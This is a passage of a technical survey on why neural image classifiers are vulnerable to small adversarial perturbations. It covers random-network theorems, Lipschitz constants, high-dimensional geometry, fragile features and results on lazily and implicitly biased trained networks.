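Their example of what can go wrong is the activation $\psi(t)=\max(0,t-1)$, which is zero unless the weighted sum exceeds 1. With weights of variance $1/d$, the weighted sums have a standard deviation equal to the input's root-mean-square value. If that value is 1, about 16% of units have nonzero output, and if it is 0.5, about 2% do. If it is 0.2, the probability for each unit is about three in ten million, so a layer of 1,000 units almost certainly outputs only zeros.

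The output is then exactly zero, and so is every derivative. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged, as does a multi-step attack that starts from the same input. The network gives the same output for all sufficiently small inputs, so this robustness isn't useful. A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee that larger perturbations are harmless. For an input with a root-mean-square value of 0.1, an attacker could ignore the gradient and align a sign step with one unit's weights. At $d=3072$, changing each coordinate by about 0.023 would switch that unit on, although this is 23% of the input's size.

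### Biases and input scale

The activation in this example is a ReLU with a bias of $-1$. Random biases centred on zero don't silence a layer this way, because about half of the units stay active. But they make the prediction harder to flip, and this effect grows with depth.

Suppose the biases in each hidden layer add a fraction $r$ of the input's contribution to the output variance. The typical critical budget of a wide ReLU network with $H$ hidden layers then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+Hr}$, as long as the linear prediction holds. With $r=0.1$, this factor is 1.4 for ten hidden layers and 3.3 for 100.

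Halving the input makes the fraction $r$ four times as large, so in the ten-layer example the factor rises from 1.4 to 2.2. For very small inputs, the biases determine almost the whole output, and small relative changes to the input rarely flip the prediction. For large inputs, the biases hardly matter. Dirksen and colleagues prove that far enough from the origin, the gradient stays close to that of the same network without biases. The distance in their proof includes a factor of $3^H$, so it can be very large for a deep network.

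### The largest gradient at any input

So far the input has been fixed before the weights are drawn. A stricter measure of robustness looks for the input where the network is most sensitive. The $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest value of

$$\frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{\|x-y\|_\infty}$$

over all pairs of different inputs. For a ReLU network, it equals the largest absolute sum of the gradient at any input where the gradient exists.

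In wide networks without biases, the largest absolute sum exceeds the typical one by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$. Dirksen and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound when the width is at least a constant times $dH^6\ln(eH)$, so a better proof could not remove the logarithm of the depth.

The logarithm is related to the distance over which the gradient stays stable, which shrinks as depth grows. In a network with $H$ hidden layers, gradients at inputs more than about $1/H$ radians apart are largely unrelated. A sphere in $d$ dimensions fits roughly $H^d$ inputs at that spacing, and the largest of $H^d$ Gaussian variables exceeds a typical one by a factor of order $\sqrt{d\ln H}$. The proof of the lower bound uses this idea by fixing one direction, taking many inputs spaced about $1/H$ apart, and comparing the outputs slightly to either side of each.

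A consequence is that even a very plain perturbation can be as damaging as an attack. If the fixed direction is "brighten every coordinate equally", there is some input at which this changes the output at the worst-case rate, up to a constant. Dirksen and colleagues obtain similar results for other norms. The table gives the change in output per unit of perturbation, up to constants and with the weight scale used here:

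| Norm that limits the perturbation | At a typical input | At the worst input |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt{d\ln(eH)}$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $1$ | $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\sqrt{(\ln d)/d}$ | $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$ |

Under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the worst input is only slightly more vulnerable than a typical one. Under $\ell_1$ attacks, which can put the whole change into one pixel, the gap is about a factor of 20 at $d=3072$ even with one hidden layer, ignoring unknown constants.

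### How much the bounds have improved

Earlier bounds allowed for a far greater effect of depth. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, proved an upper bound on the $\ell_2$ constant for networks of width $N$. With the weight scale used here, it is

$$C\,(3\sqrt2)^H\sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}}.$$

For ten hidden layers, the factor $(3\sqrt2)^H$ is about 1.9 million, while $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$ is 1.8. The bound for the average replaces $3\sqrt2$ with $2\sqrt2$, which is about the most that one square weight matrix can stretch any vector. The bound therefore allows for an input stretched nearly as much as possible in every layer, although real signals in a wide random network are stretched far less.

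The older result still covers cases that the newer one doesn't, because it requires a width of only $N>d+2$ and allows biases from any distribution. For one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues also determine the $\ell_2$ constant up to a fixed factor with almost no condition on the width. For deeper networks with Gaussian biases, Dirksen and colleagues replace the factor $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$ in their upper bound with $\sqrt H+\sqrt{\ln N}$. Their lower bound is unchanged, so the effect of depth in networks with biases remains uncertain.

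### Multi-step attacks and certificates

The bound on the largest absolute sum also limits how much a multi-step attack (PGD) can gain by recomputing the gradient. In a wide network without biases, the attack changes the output by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$ times the linear effect of one sign step. Even with $H = 100$ hidden layers, the square root is only 2.4.

The actual gain from recomputing the gradient is probably smaller in shallow networks, since the worst input may be far from the one under attack. When $H$ is well below $\sqrt d$, the gradient hardly changes direction within the perturbation budget, so recomputing it helps little. In deeper networks, a single step changes the output less than the linear approximation predicts, so an attack that follows the gradient as it changes direction could succeed where one step fails.

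Dividing $|f(x)|$ by the $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant gives a certified budget, below which no perturbation can flip the prediction. In a wide random network without biases, this budget is within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$ of the sign step's critical budget under the linear approximation. Replacing the Lipschitz constant with a bound found by multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors makes the certified budget much smaller. For ten hidden layers, this could shrink the budget by a factor of about $(2\sqrt2)^{10}\approx33{,}000$, which would reduce 0.015 to 0.0000005.

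Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a given network is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds. LipSDP, for example, bounds the $\ell_2$ constant using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, and other researchers later extended it to $\ell_\infty$. Wide random networks could help test such methods, because theory already gives their Lipschitz constants to within a constant factor. If a method's bound for these networks grows exponentially with depth, the excess comes from the method.

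## Other explanations of why high dimension brings vulnerability

In thousands of dimensions, almost all of one half of a sphere is close to the other half, whereas in three dimensions most of it is far away. More generally, any classifier that divides a high-dimensional sphere between two classes of similar size leaves most points near the boundary. This gives an explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't involve gradients or networks.

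Take a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$ and is approximately Gaussian. Now split the sphere by the sign of the first coordinate. A point in the negative half with first coordinate $-t$ is about $t$ away from the positive half, so the share of the negative half within a distance $r$ is about

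$$2\Phi(r\sqrt d)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The table shows how far one must go from one half to reach 95% of the other:

| Dimensions | Angle that reaches 95% of the other half |
|---|---|
| 3 | 72° |
| 100 | 11° |
| 3,072 | 2.0° |
| 150,528 | 0.29° |

By the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, of all regions covering half the sphere, the half-sphere has the fewest points within any given distance of it. A different dividing line therefore can't keep more points far from the other side. Among smaller regions of equal size, a round cap has the fewest points within any given distance. If a region covers 1% of the sphere, the average distance to it is at most about $2.3/\sqrt d$.

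The same formula gives the share of wide random ReLU networks that a gradient step flips, where $r$ is the step's length relative to the input's. Both results depend on the angle between an input and a weight vector, and it makes no difference which of the two is random.

### What the theorems assume about the data

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the argument on an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. For any classifier that misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt d$.

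A ReLU network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million test points. A multi-step attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance to an error could be at most 0.23, so the network may have been nearly as robust as its accuracy permitted.

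This argument applies only if the classifier makes some errors. A perfect classifier could be robust, because the two spheres are 0.3 apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier for this dataset that makes almost no mistakes even under attack.

On real images, networks fall much further short of the bound. For the MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of the images and was an average distance of 6.59 from them. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone would have allowed it to be about five times as robust.

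Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to data that aren't spread evenly. Let $V$ be the highest density of a class, relative to the uniform density on the sphere, and suppose the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the sphere. For a random point from the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that an adversarial example lies within a distance $r$ is at least

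$$1-V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(d-1)r^2/2}.$$

With $d=3072$ and $r=0.05$, the bound is 99% for uniform data and 86% for $V=10$. But if the class is concentrated enough that $V=e^{100}$, the bound guarantees nothing for $r$ below 0.25. Real images may well be that concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of concentration from the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST images, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness, relative to the image's norm, is the same at every size. Ordinary classifiers still became easier to fool as the images grew, which must come from how they were trained. In another comparison, classifiers of colour photographs with 3,072 inputs were far more fragile than classifiers of enlarged digits with 3,136 inputs.

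*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function generates each image from $k$ independent Gaussian numbers. If moving those numbers by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$, and no class has more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images are within a distance $2L$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. If images are scaled so that their typical length is about $\sqrt k$, this distance is relatively small when $k$ is large and $L$ is not. The theorem applies to every classifier, including human vision, so if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

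Using a generator with $k=100$ for small colour photographs, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that at least a quarter of images must have an adversarial example within 10% of a typical image's length. They found adversarial examples within about 0.02% for ordinary trained networks, and within 0.2% for a network trained to resist attacks. The geometric limit therefore accounts for little of the fragility they measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

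The argument is even weaker for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the kind FGSM uses, because Shafahi and colleagues' bound for them doesn't improve with dimension when pixels range from 0 to 1. For example, if a classifier's prediction depends only on whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, and that pixel's values are uniformly distributed, a perturbation of up to 8/255 can flip the prediction on about 6% of images at any resolution. A random network is different because its gradient is dense, so a sign step can use every pixel.

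### Rotating the first layer

These theorems fix the classifier and draw the input at random, whereas the random-network theorems fix the input and draw the weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) connects the two approaches using rotations. Rotating the input has the same effect as applying the opposite rotation to the first layer's weights, and rotated Gaussian weights are exactly as likely as the originals.

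Suppose the input has $S$ positions with $q$ channels each. A rotation acts on the $q$ channels in the same way at every position. The proof then has four steps:

1. Draw a random network $g$ and an independent random rotation $U$, and define $f(x)=g(U^{-1}x)$. This $f$ has the same distribution as $g$.
2. With $g$ fixed, $U^{-1}x$ is a random choice among all the rotated versions of $x$.
3. If $g$ is positive on a large enough share of these versions and negative on a large enough share, an isoperimetric inequality for rotations shows that almost every version is close to both signs.
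4. Rotating back doesn't change distances, so $f$ has both signs close to $x$.

The third step requires both signs to be common. This is automatic for odd activations such as tanh when the network has no biases. Negating the input then negates the output, and if $q$ is even, this negation is itself a rotation, so neither sign can occur in more than half of the versions. The theorem therefore puts no limit on width or depth. Only the first layer has to be random, as long as the later layers don't depend on its weights.

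With probability at least $1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, the output is exactly zero or an input with a different sign lies within a distance of

$$\frac{\tau\,\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}}{\sqrt{q-2}}.$$

Here $\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the spectral norm of the input written as a $q$ by $S$ matrix. It equals the input's Euclidean length if every position has the same channel values up to a scalar multiple, and is much smaller if the positions are unrelated.

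A probability of 95% requires $\tau\approx10.9$. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, which counts as one position with 3,072 channels, the guaranteed distance is 20% of the input's length. The sphere's own inequality gives 3.5% for the same network. A colour image has only three channels, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

ReLU networks need an extra argument because they could give almost all the rotated versions the same sign. Daniely rules this out, with high probability, for networks of any fixed depth whose channel counts grow faster than the logarithm of the input dimension. The proof takes a growing number of random rotated versions and shows that the hidden layers keep them apart. The final layer's Gaussian weights then almost certainly make some outputs positive and others negative. The networks can be arbitrarily wide, but their depth must stay fixed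 because a very deep ReLU network can give every input the same sign.

### A nearby flip that the gradient can't find

The isoperimetric argument, including Daniely's version of it, proves that adversarial examples exist but doesn't show how to find them. FGSM relies on the gradient to find them, and two networks can have identical decision boundaries but very different gradients. For example, if we replace a network's output with its sign, its predictions and adversarial examples stay the same, but the gradient becomes zero wherever it exists, so FGSM does nothing.

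Shafahi and colleagues mention flat outputs of this kind as one reason why adversarial examples might be hard to compute even when they are unavoidable. The one-step theorems therefore go beyond what geometry can establish by proving that, in a random network of fixed depth, the gradient is large and stable enough for a single gradient calculation to lead to a flip.

Without a gradient, an attacker could try random perturbations, but these rarely work. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an input at a distance $a$ from a flat boundary. A perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $b\ge a$ crosses the boundary with probability at most

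$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{a^2}{b^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For $d=3072$, this is about one in ten million when the ball's radius is ten times the adversarial distance, and about $3\times10^{-28}$ when it is five times that distance.

They compared this with networks trained to separate pairs of classes of small colour photographs. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls of several sizes:

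| Radius of the ball relative to the attack's length | Images that at least one random perturbation flipped |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 41% |

Noise was much weaker than the attack, but stronger than the formula predicts. By the formula, 2,000 draws of noise ten times as long as the attack perturbation should flip at most 0.02% of the images. Either the boundaries curve toward the images, or the attack often missed the closest boundary point.

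The formula also assumes that the distance to the boundary doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. The distance shrinks in an example from Sutton and colleagues, where two classes fill the two halves of a ball. Most points are within about $1/\sqrt d$ of the boundary, and noise of a fixed size flips a constant share of them in any dimension.

Random networks resemble this second case. Noise with a fraction $\rho$ of the input's length flips a random linear unit with probability about $\arctan(\rho)/\pi$, regardless of dimension. De Palma and colleagues give a similar guarantee for a direction chosen in advance, with a chance of failure proportional to $\rho$. At $d=3072$, noise of relative size $1/\sqrt d\approx0.018$ flips about 0.6% of random linear units, while a sign step of the same size flips 58%. A tester could therefore find the weakness of a random network by testing noise on a few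 hundred redraws of the weights, but not by adding noise to one input whose output is far from zero.

### If the output grows as fast as the perturbation's effect

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear argument considers only the change in the output. They argue that if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image grows, the output $w\cdot x$ also grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The ratio of the change to the output then stays constant, so in their view high dimension does not explain the vulnerability.

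They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, the perturbations needed a length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these lengths by the square root of the number of pixels gives 0.16 and 0.155, so the change per pixel was almost the same even though the dimension was 51 times as high.

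Whether the objection holds depends on how the weights relate to the data. It fails for random weights of any fixed scale because the products $w_ix_i$ mostly cancel, so the output grows only like $\sqrt d$ while the sign step's effect grows like $d$. The critical budget $\epsilon^*$ therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

Now suppose that the weights match a pattern in the data. Let $s_i=\pm1$ be a fixed pattern, $y=\pm1$ the class and $m$ the size of each weight, and let

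$$x_i=\mu s_iy+\sigma z_i,\qquad w_i=ms_i,\qquad \mu^2+\sigma^2=1,$$

where the $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. Each input carries a weak signal of size $\mu$, and the weights add the signals up:

$$w\cdot x=m\big(\mu d\,y+\sigma\sqrt d\,Z\big),\qquad \|w\|_1=md,\qquad \epsilon^*=\Big|\mu y+\frac{\sigma Z}{\sqrt d}\Big|\approx\mu.$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The output and the sign step's effect both grow like $d$, and the critical budget settles at $\mu$, as the objection predicts. For $\mu=0.1$:

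| Inputs | Average critical budget, random weights | Average critical budget, aligned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.10 |

An example from Tanay and Griffin shows how large the difference can be on the same images. In their 100 by 100 images, the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black or entirely white. A trained linear classifier ignores the left half and gives equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker must change each pixel on the right by 0.5 to reach the boundary, which turns that half grey, and a person would also place the result halfway between the classes. With random weights and no bias, the required change per pixel would average about 0.008 for the white images, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

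Aligned weights don't guarantee robustness, though. Higher dimension makes an accurate linear classifier more fragile when the evidence is spread over more, weaker signals. In the model above, 99% accuracy requires a signal of $\mu\approx0.042$ with 3,072 inputs, but only $\mu\approx0.006$ with 150,528. A classifier can then be accurate even though tiny changes to every input would cancel its evidence. Enlarging an image by copying pixels doesn't make the classifier more fragile, because it leaves $\mu$ unchanged.

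Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. An untilted boundary lies halfway between the average images of the two classes, perpendicular to the line between them. Tilting it toward a direction in which the data hardly vary changes few predictions but brings it closer to every image. In one of their examples, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the predictions but reduces the typical distance to the boundary by a factor of about six.

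"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" found that strong tilting in trained linear classifiers came from overfitting, and that regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced it. Tilt is the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line between the class averages. In a random linear unit the two are nearly perpendicular, so the tilt is almost maximal without any training. The geometric description therefore fits random weights, but overfitting can't be the cause of their tilt.

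### Predictive but fragile features

The aligned model with a small $\mu$ is a simple case of a more general theory. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Standard training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with the ones people use.

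"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function $h$ that assigns a number to an input. A feature is useful if $y\,h(x)$ is positive on average, and robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input. In the aligned model, the feature $h(x)=\sum_i s_ix_i$ gives $y\,h(x)$ an average of $\mu d$, which a sign step reduces to $(\mu-\epsilon)d$. The feature is useful for any positive $\mu$, but a budget $\epsilon$ above $\mu$ makes it point to the wrong class on average.

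In one experiment, they chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly so that a trained network predicted that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images performed well on the original, correctly labelled test set, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that really do predict the classes.

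In a second experiment, they altered the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Standard training on these images gave a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's features, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. This is good evidence that the data can cause fragility, since the training method was the same in both cases.

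The theory also explains why an adversarial example for one trained network often fools another, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) acknowledges despite its title. Separately trained networks learn some of the same fragile features. But Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example relies on such features, and they cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that doesn't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights.

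By that definition, the flips in random networks are bugs. A random network has learned no features because it has seen no data, so the theory can't explain why its predictions flip. It could explain how training changes the existing fragility by replacing random directions with ones that predict the label.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about transfer. If we draw two random networks independently, their gradients are unrelated, and a sign step computed for one acts on the other like random noise. For shallow networks with 3,072 inputs, a step that flips the predictions of 58% of the networks it targets would flip those of only about 0.6% of the others. The mislabelling experiment should also fail if the perturbations come from a random network, because they would contain no information about the real classes. A network trained on those images with randomly chosen labels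 should do no better than chance on the original test set.

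## What carries over to trained networks

The results about random networks carry over most directly to lazy training, in which a very wide network learns its task while each weight hardly moves from its random starting value. This is possible because small changes in many units add up. Much of deep learning theory relies on lazy training, since a network that stays this close to its starting weights is almost linear in its weights and therefore easier to analyse.

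### Weights that stay near their starting values

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proved that one gradient step still flips the predictions of lazily trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The inputs have length 1 and the first-layer weights start with variance 1, so each of the $m$ hidden units starts with a weight vector of length about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Training may move each vector by up to $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its starting point, for some constant $C_0$, and does not change the output weights. With input dimension 784, 100,000 hidden units and $C_0=10$, the limit is about 0.03, or 0.1% of the vector's initial length.

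The proof bounds three quantities after this movement:

1. The output stays small. Each unit's weighted sum changes by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$. The network adds up $m$ units and divides by $\sqrt m$, so the output changes by at most $C_0$.
2. The gradient stays long. Training switches at most about $C_0\sqrt m$ units on or off, which is a small share of a wide layer, and the gradient's length remains at least $\sqrt d/4$.
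3. The gradient stays nearly constant over the step, by an extension of Bubeck and colleagues' grid argument.

A gradient step of order $1/\sqrt d$ in length is therefore enough to flip the prediction. The result holds for all weights within the limit simultaneously, so it does not depend on the labels or the training method. For any data on the unit sphere, at least 90% of inputs are close to a point that the network misclassifies, however accurate the network is on unperturbed inputs.

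The width must lie between roughly $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$. With the constants set to 1, this is possible only if the input has at least about 3 million coordinates. The same bounds extend the result to the sign step, which the theorem doesn't cover. Training changes the gradient by a vanishing fraction of its length, so the gradient stays dense, and the third bound holds in every direction.

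The effect appeared in experiments at ordinary sizes. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels, stopping if any unit reached the movement limit. All the networks had test errors below 1%. The smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction, measured relative to the input, shrank like $1/\sqrt d$ and grew when they raised $C_0$ from 10 to 40.

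They also trained networks on attacked images, pulling the weights back inside the limit after every update. With 1,000 hidden units and $C_0=10$, accuracy under a multi-step attack (PGD) fell sharply to zero once the perturbation was longer than about $5/\sqrt d$. They then fixed the perturbation's length at 0.2 and the dimension at 784, and raised the limit on how far the weights could move. The networks became completely robust to the attack once the limit exceeded about $25/\sqrt m$, which for 1,000 hidden units is only 3% of each weight vector's initial length.

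Such a small movement can matter because training coordinates it across units. The random weights mostly cancel, so the initial output is typically about 0.7. If training moves every active unit's weights to raise the output for one input, that output rises by $C_0/2$, or 12.5 for $C_0=25$. The initial gradient has a length of about 20, so a perturbation of length 0.2 changes the output by only about 4. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds for any fixed $C_0$, because the required step can grow with $C_0$.

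### Training that prefers small weights

Practical training often moves the weights much further. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can then create fragility of its own, even when a robust network would fit the same data. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and biases, trained in infinitesimally small steps on a logistic or exponential loss. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for

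$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every example } i,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases. Training therefore favours small weights that still give every example an output of at least 1 in the right direction. For a linear classifier, smaller weights put the boundary farther from the data. In a ReLU network they can bring it closer.

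Suppose there are $d$ training inputs, where input $i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ at coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. The first half have label $+1$ and the rest have label $-1$. Two networks with $d$ hidden units fit these data:

$$f_A(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{2x_j}{\sqrt d}-1\right),\qquad f_B(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Both networks output exactly 1 or $-1$ on every training input, but $f_B$ does so with smaller weights and no biases. In $f_A$, a coordinate has to rise from zero to $\sqrt d/2$ before it turns on another unit, so flipping the prediction takes a perturbation at least that long. In $f_B$, all the other units are already at their switching points. Adding $4/\sqrt d$ to each coordinate that belongs to a negative example changes a positive example's output from 1 to $-1$. This perturbation is about 2.8 long whatever $d$ is, whereas $f_A$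 withstands perturbations up to length 28 when $d=3072$.

FGSM would not find this attack. Software usually sets a ReLU's slope to zero at its switching point, so the gradient of $f_B$ at a training input involves only one coordinate. Moving that coordinate can bring the output to zero but not past it. After a tiny random change to the input, about half of the other units are on, and a gradient step of length 2.8 reaches the boundary.

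The general theorem covers $n$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a fixed share of each label. The attack is a multiple of

$$\sum_i y_i x_i,$$

which the attacker subtracts from positive examples and adds to negative ones. A perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ flips every training example. The proof moves a positive example in two stages. The first brings all the units with negative output weights up to their switching points, which may not change the output at all. The second pushes those units further, and the output falls below zero.

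This attack depends only on the training data, so the same vector works on every network to which training can converge, whereas attacks on independently drawn random networks don't transfer. The attack isn't a gradient step, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker could find it from the gradient at the input.

For random inputs with $d=3072$, the theorem covers at most about eight training examples. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets of up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. A single vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still flipped the prediction for every example whose output was within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of each training set. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

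Random labels contain no pattern to learn beyond the training set. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for data with a real pattern. Their inputs form $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres $\mu_q$ of length $\sqrt d$, and every point in a cluster has the same label $y_q$. Given about $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, the same kind of training produces a network that classifies new points accurately, yet one fixed perturbation of length order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips its predictions on nearly all of them. A network with one unit for each cluster can withstand perturbations up to length $\sqrt d/8$ on the same data.

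A linear classifier shows where the factor of $\sqrt k$ comes from. Let its weights be

$$w=\frac1d\sum_{q=1}^k y_q\mu_q.$$

At the centre of a cluster, only that cluster's term contributes, so the output is about 1 in absolute value. The gradient contains all $k$ terms, each of length $1/\sqrt d$, so its length is $\sqrt{k/d}$ and the boundary is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ away. An attacker can therefore use all $k$ cluster directions to change an output that comes from only one of them. The robust network prevents this by keeping the units for the other clusters switched off. Frei and colleagues prove that training doesn't produce this arrangement and leaves the network sensitive to all $k$ directions.

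A gradient step on the linear classifier moves in exactly the direction of this attack, but for the ReLU network the theorem guarantees only that the fixed combination of cluster centres works as an attack.

The perturbation's size relative to the input is $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of clusters, so it doesn't depend on the number of pixels. This kind of fragility therefore gets worse with dimension only if the data also become more varied. The proof's conditions are strict enough that, with 3,072 input dimensions, exactly perpendicular centres and clusters of radius about 1, it covers at most nine clusters.

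### Directions that the data never use

Some of the initial randomness can remain however long training lasts. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider data confined to a linear subspace, with $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused. They train only the first layer of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Gradient descent updates each unit's weight vector by adding multiples of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its initial Gaussian value.

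The gradient therefore remains large in the unused directions. If half of the units are on, its component in those directions has length at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{\ell/d}$ with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. The typical length is $\sqrt{\ell/(2d)}$, the same as before training.

A second theorem uses this to flip the prediction. It takes the universal perturbation for random networks, which is the sum of all the weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight, and keeps only the part in the unused directions. After training, moving the input along this part by a distance of order $|f(x)|\sqrt{d/\ell}$ flips the prediction, if a fixed share of the units are active and have output weights of the opposite sign to the current prediction. This moves the input away from all the data, so the perturbed input is no closer to the other class.

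This is also a fixed direction rather than a gradient step. A gradient step will probably work too, because the same random weights determine the gradient in the unused directions, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. At $d=3072$, it covers only networks with fewer than ten hidden units.

Real images vary mostly along a small fraction of the available dimensions. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 95% of the variance lies in 216 of 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and in 153 of 784 for the MNIST digits. The remaining dimensions hold the other 5%, so training still changes the weights along them to some extent, and the subspace model is only an approximation.

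Training also raises the output, which makes flips harder. Suppose it raises the output to 4.6, where a logistic classifier is 99% confident, and that the data use 216 directions at every image size. The table compares the gradient step needed along the unused directions with the steps for a random network and for the linear classifier with 100 perpendicular clusters. The lengths are relative to the input and assume that the linear prediction holds:

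| Source of fragility | $d=3{,}072$ | $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, average | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Unused directions after training | 12% | 1.7% |
| 100 clusters, linear classifier | 10% | 10% |

The random weights left over from initialization preserve the $1/\sqrt d$ law after training, although the trained network in this example is about eight times as robust as the random one. Cluster directions don't follow the law if the number of clusters stays fixed as $d$ grows.

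Smaller initial weights can help after training, even though they don't help in an untrained ReLU network. Training brings the output back up but doesn't restore the weights in the unused directions. Melamed and colleagues proved that reducing the initial scale, or adding a sufficiently strong penalty on squared weights, can make the trained network more robust. Their experiments suggest that the effect extends to deeper networks. The penalty shrinks every weight a little at each step, and fitting the data doesn't reverse this in the unused directions. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the part of the weights in those directions would halve in about 14,000 steps.

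### The same architecture before and after training

These theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, so the evidence for deeper networks has to come from measurements. De Palma and colleagues trained the small residual network from their random-network experiments to decide whether an MNIST digit was odd or even and, separately, to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into two arbitrary groups of five classes. Every network exceeded 98% training accuracy. The researchers then used search-based attacks to estimate the $\ell_1$ distance to the decision boundary.

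On real MNIST digits, the median distance after training was about the same as in a random network. On CIFAR-10, training reduced it by a factor of about three. So training didn't make the networks less fragile on either dataset, and it made them more fragile on CIFAR-10.

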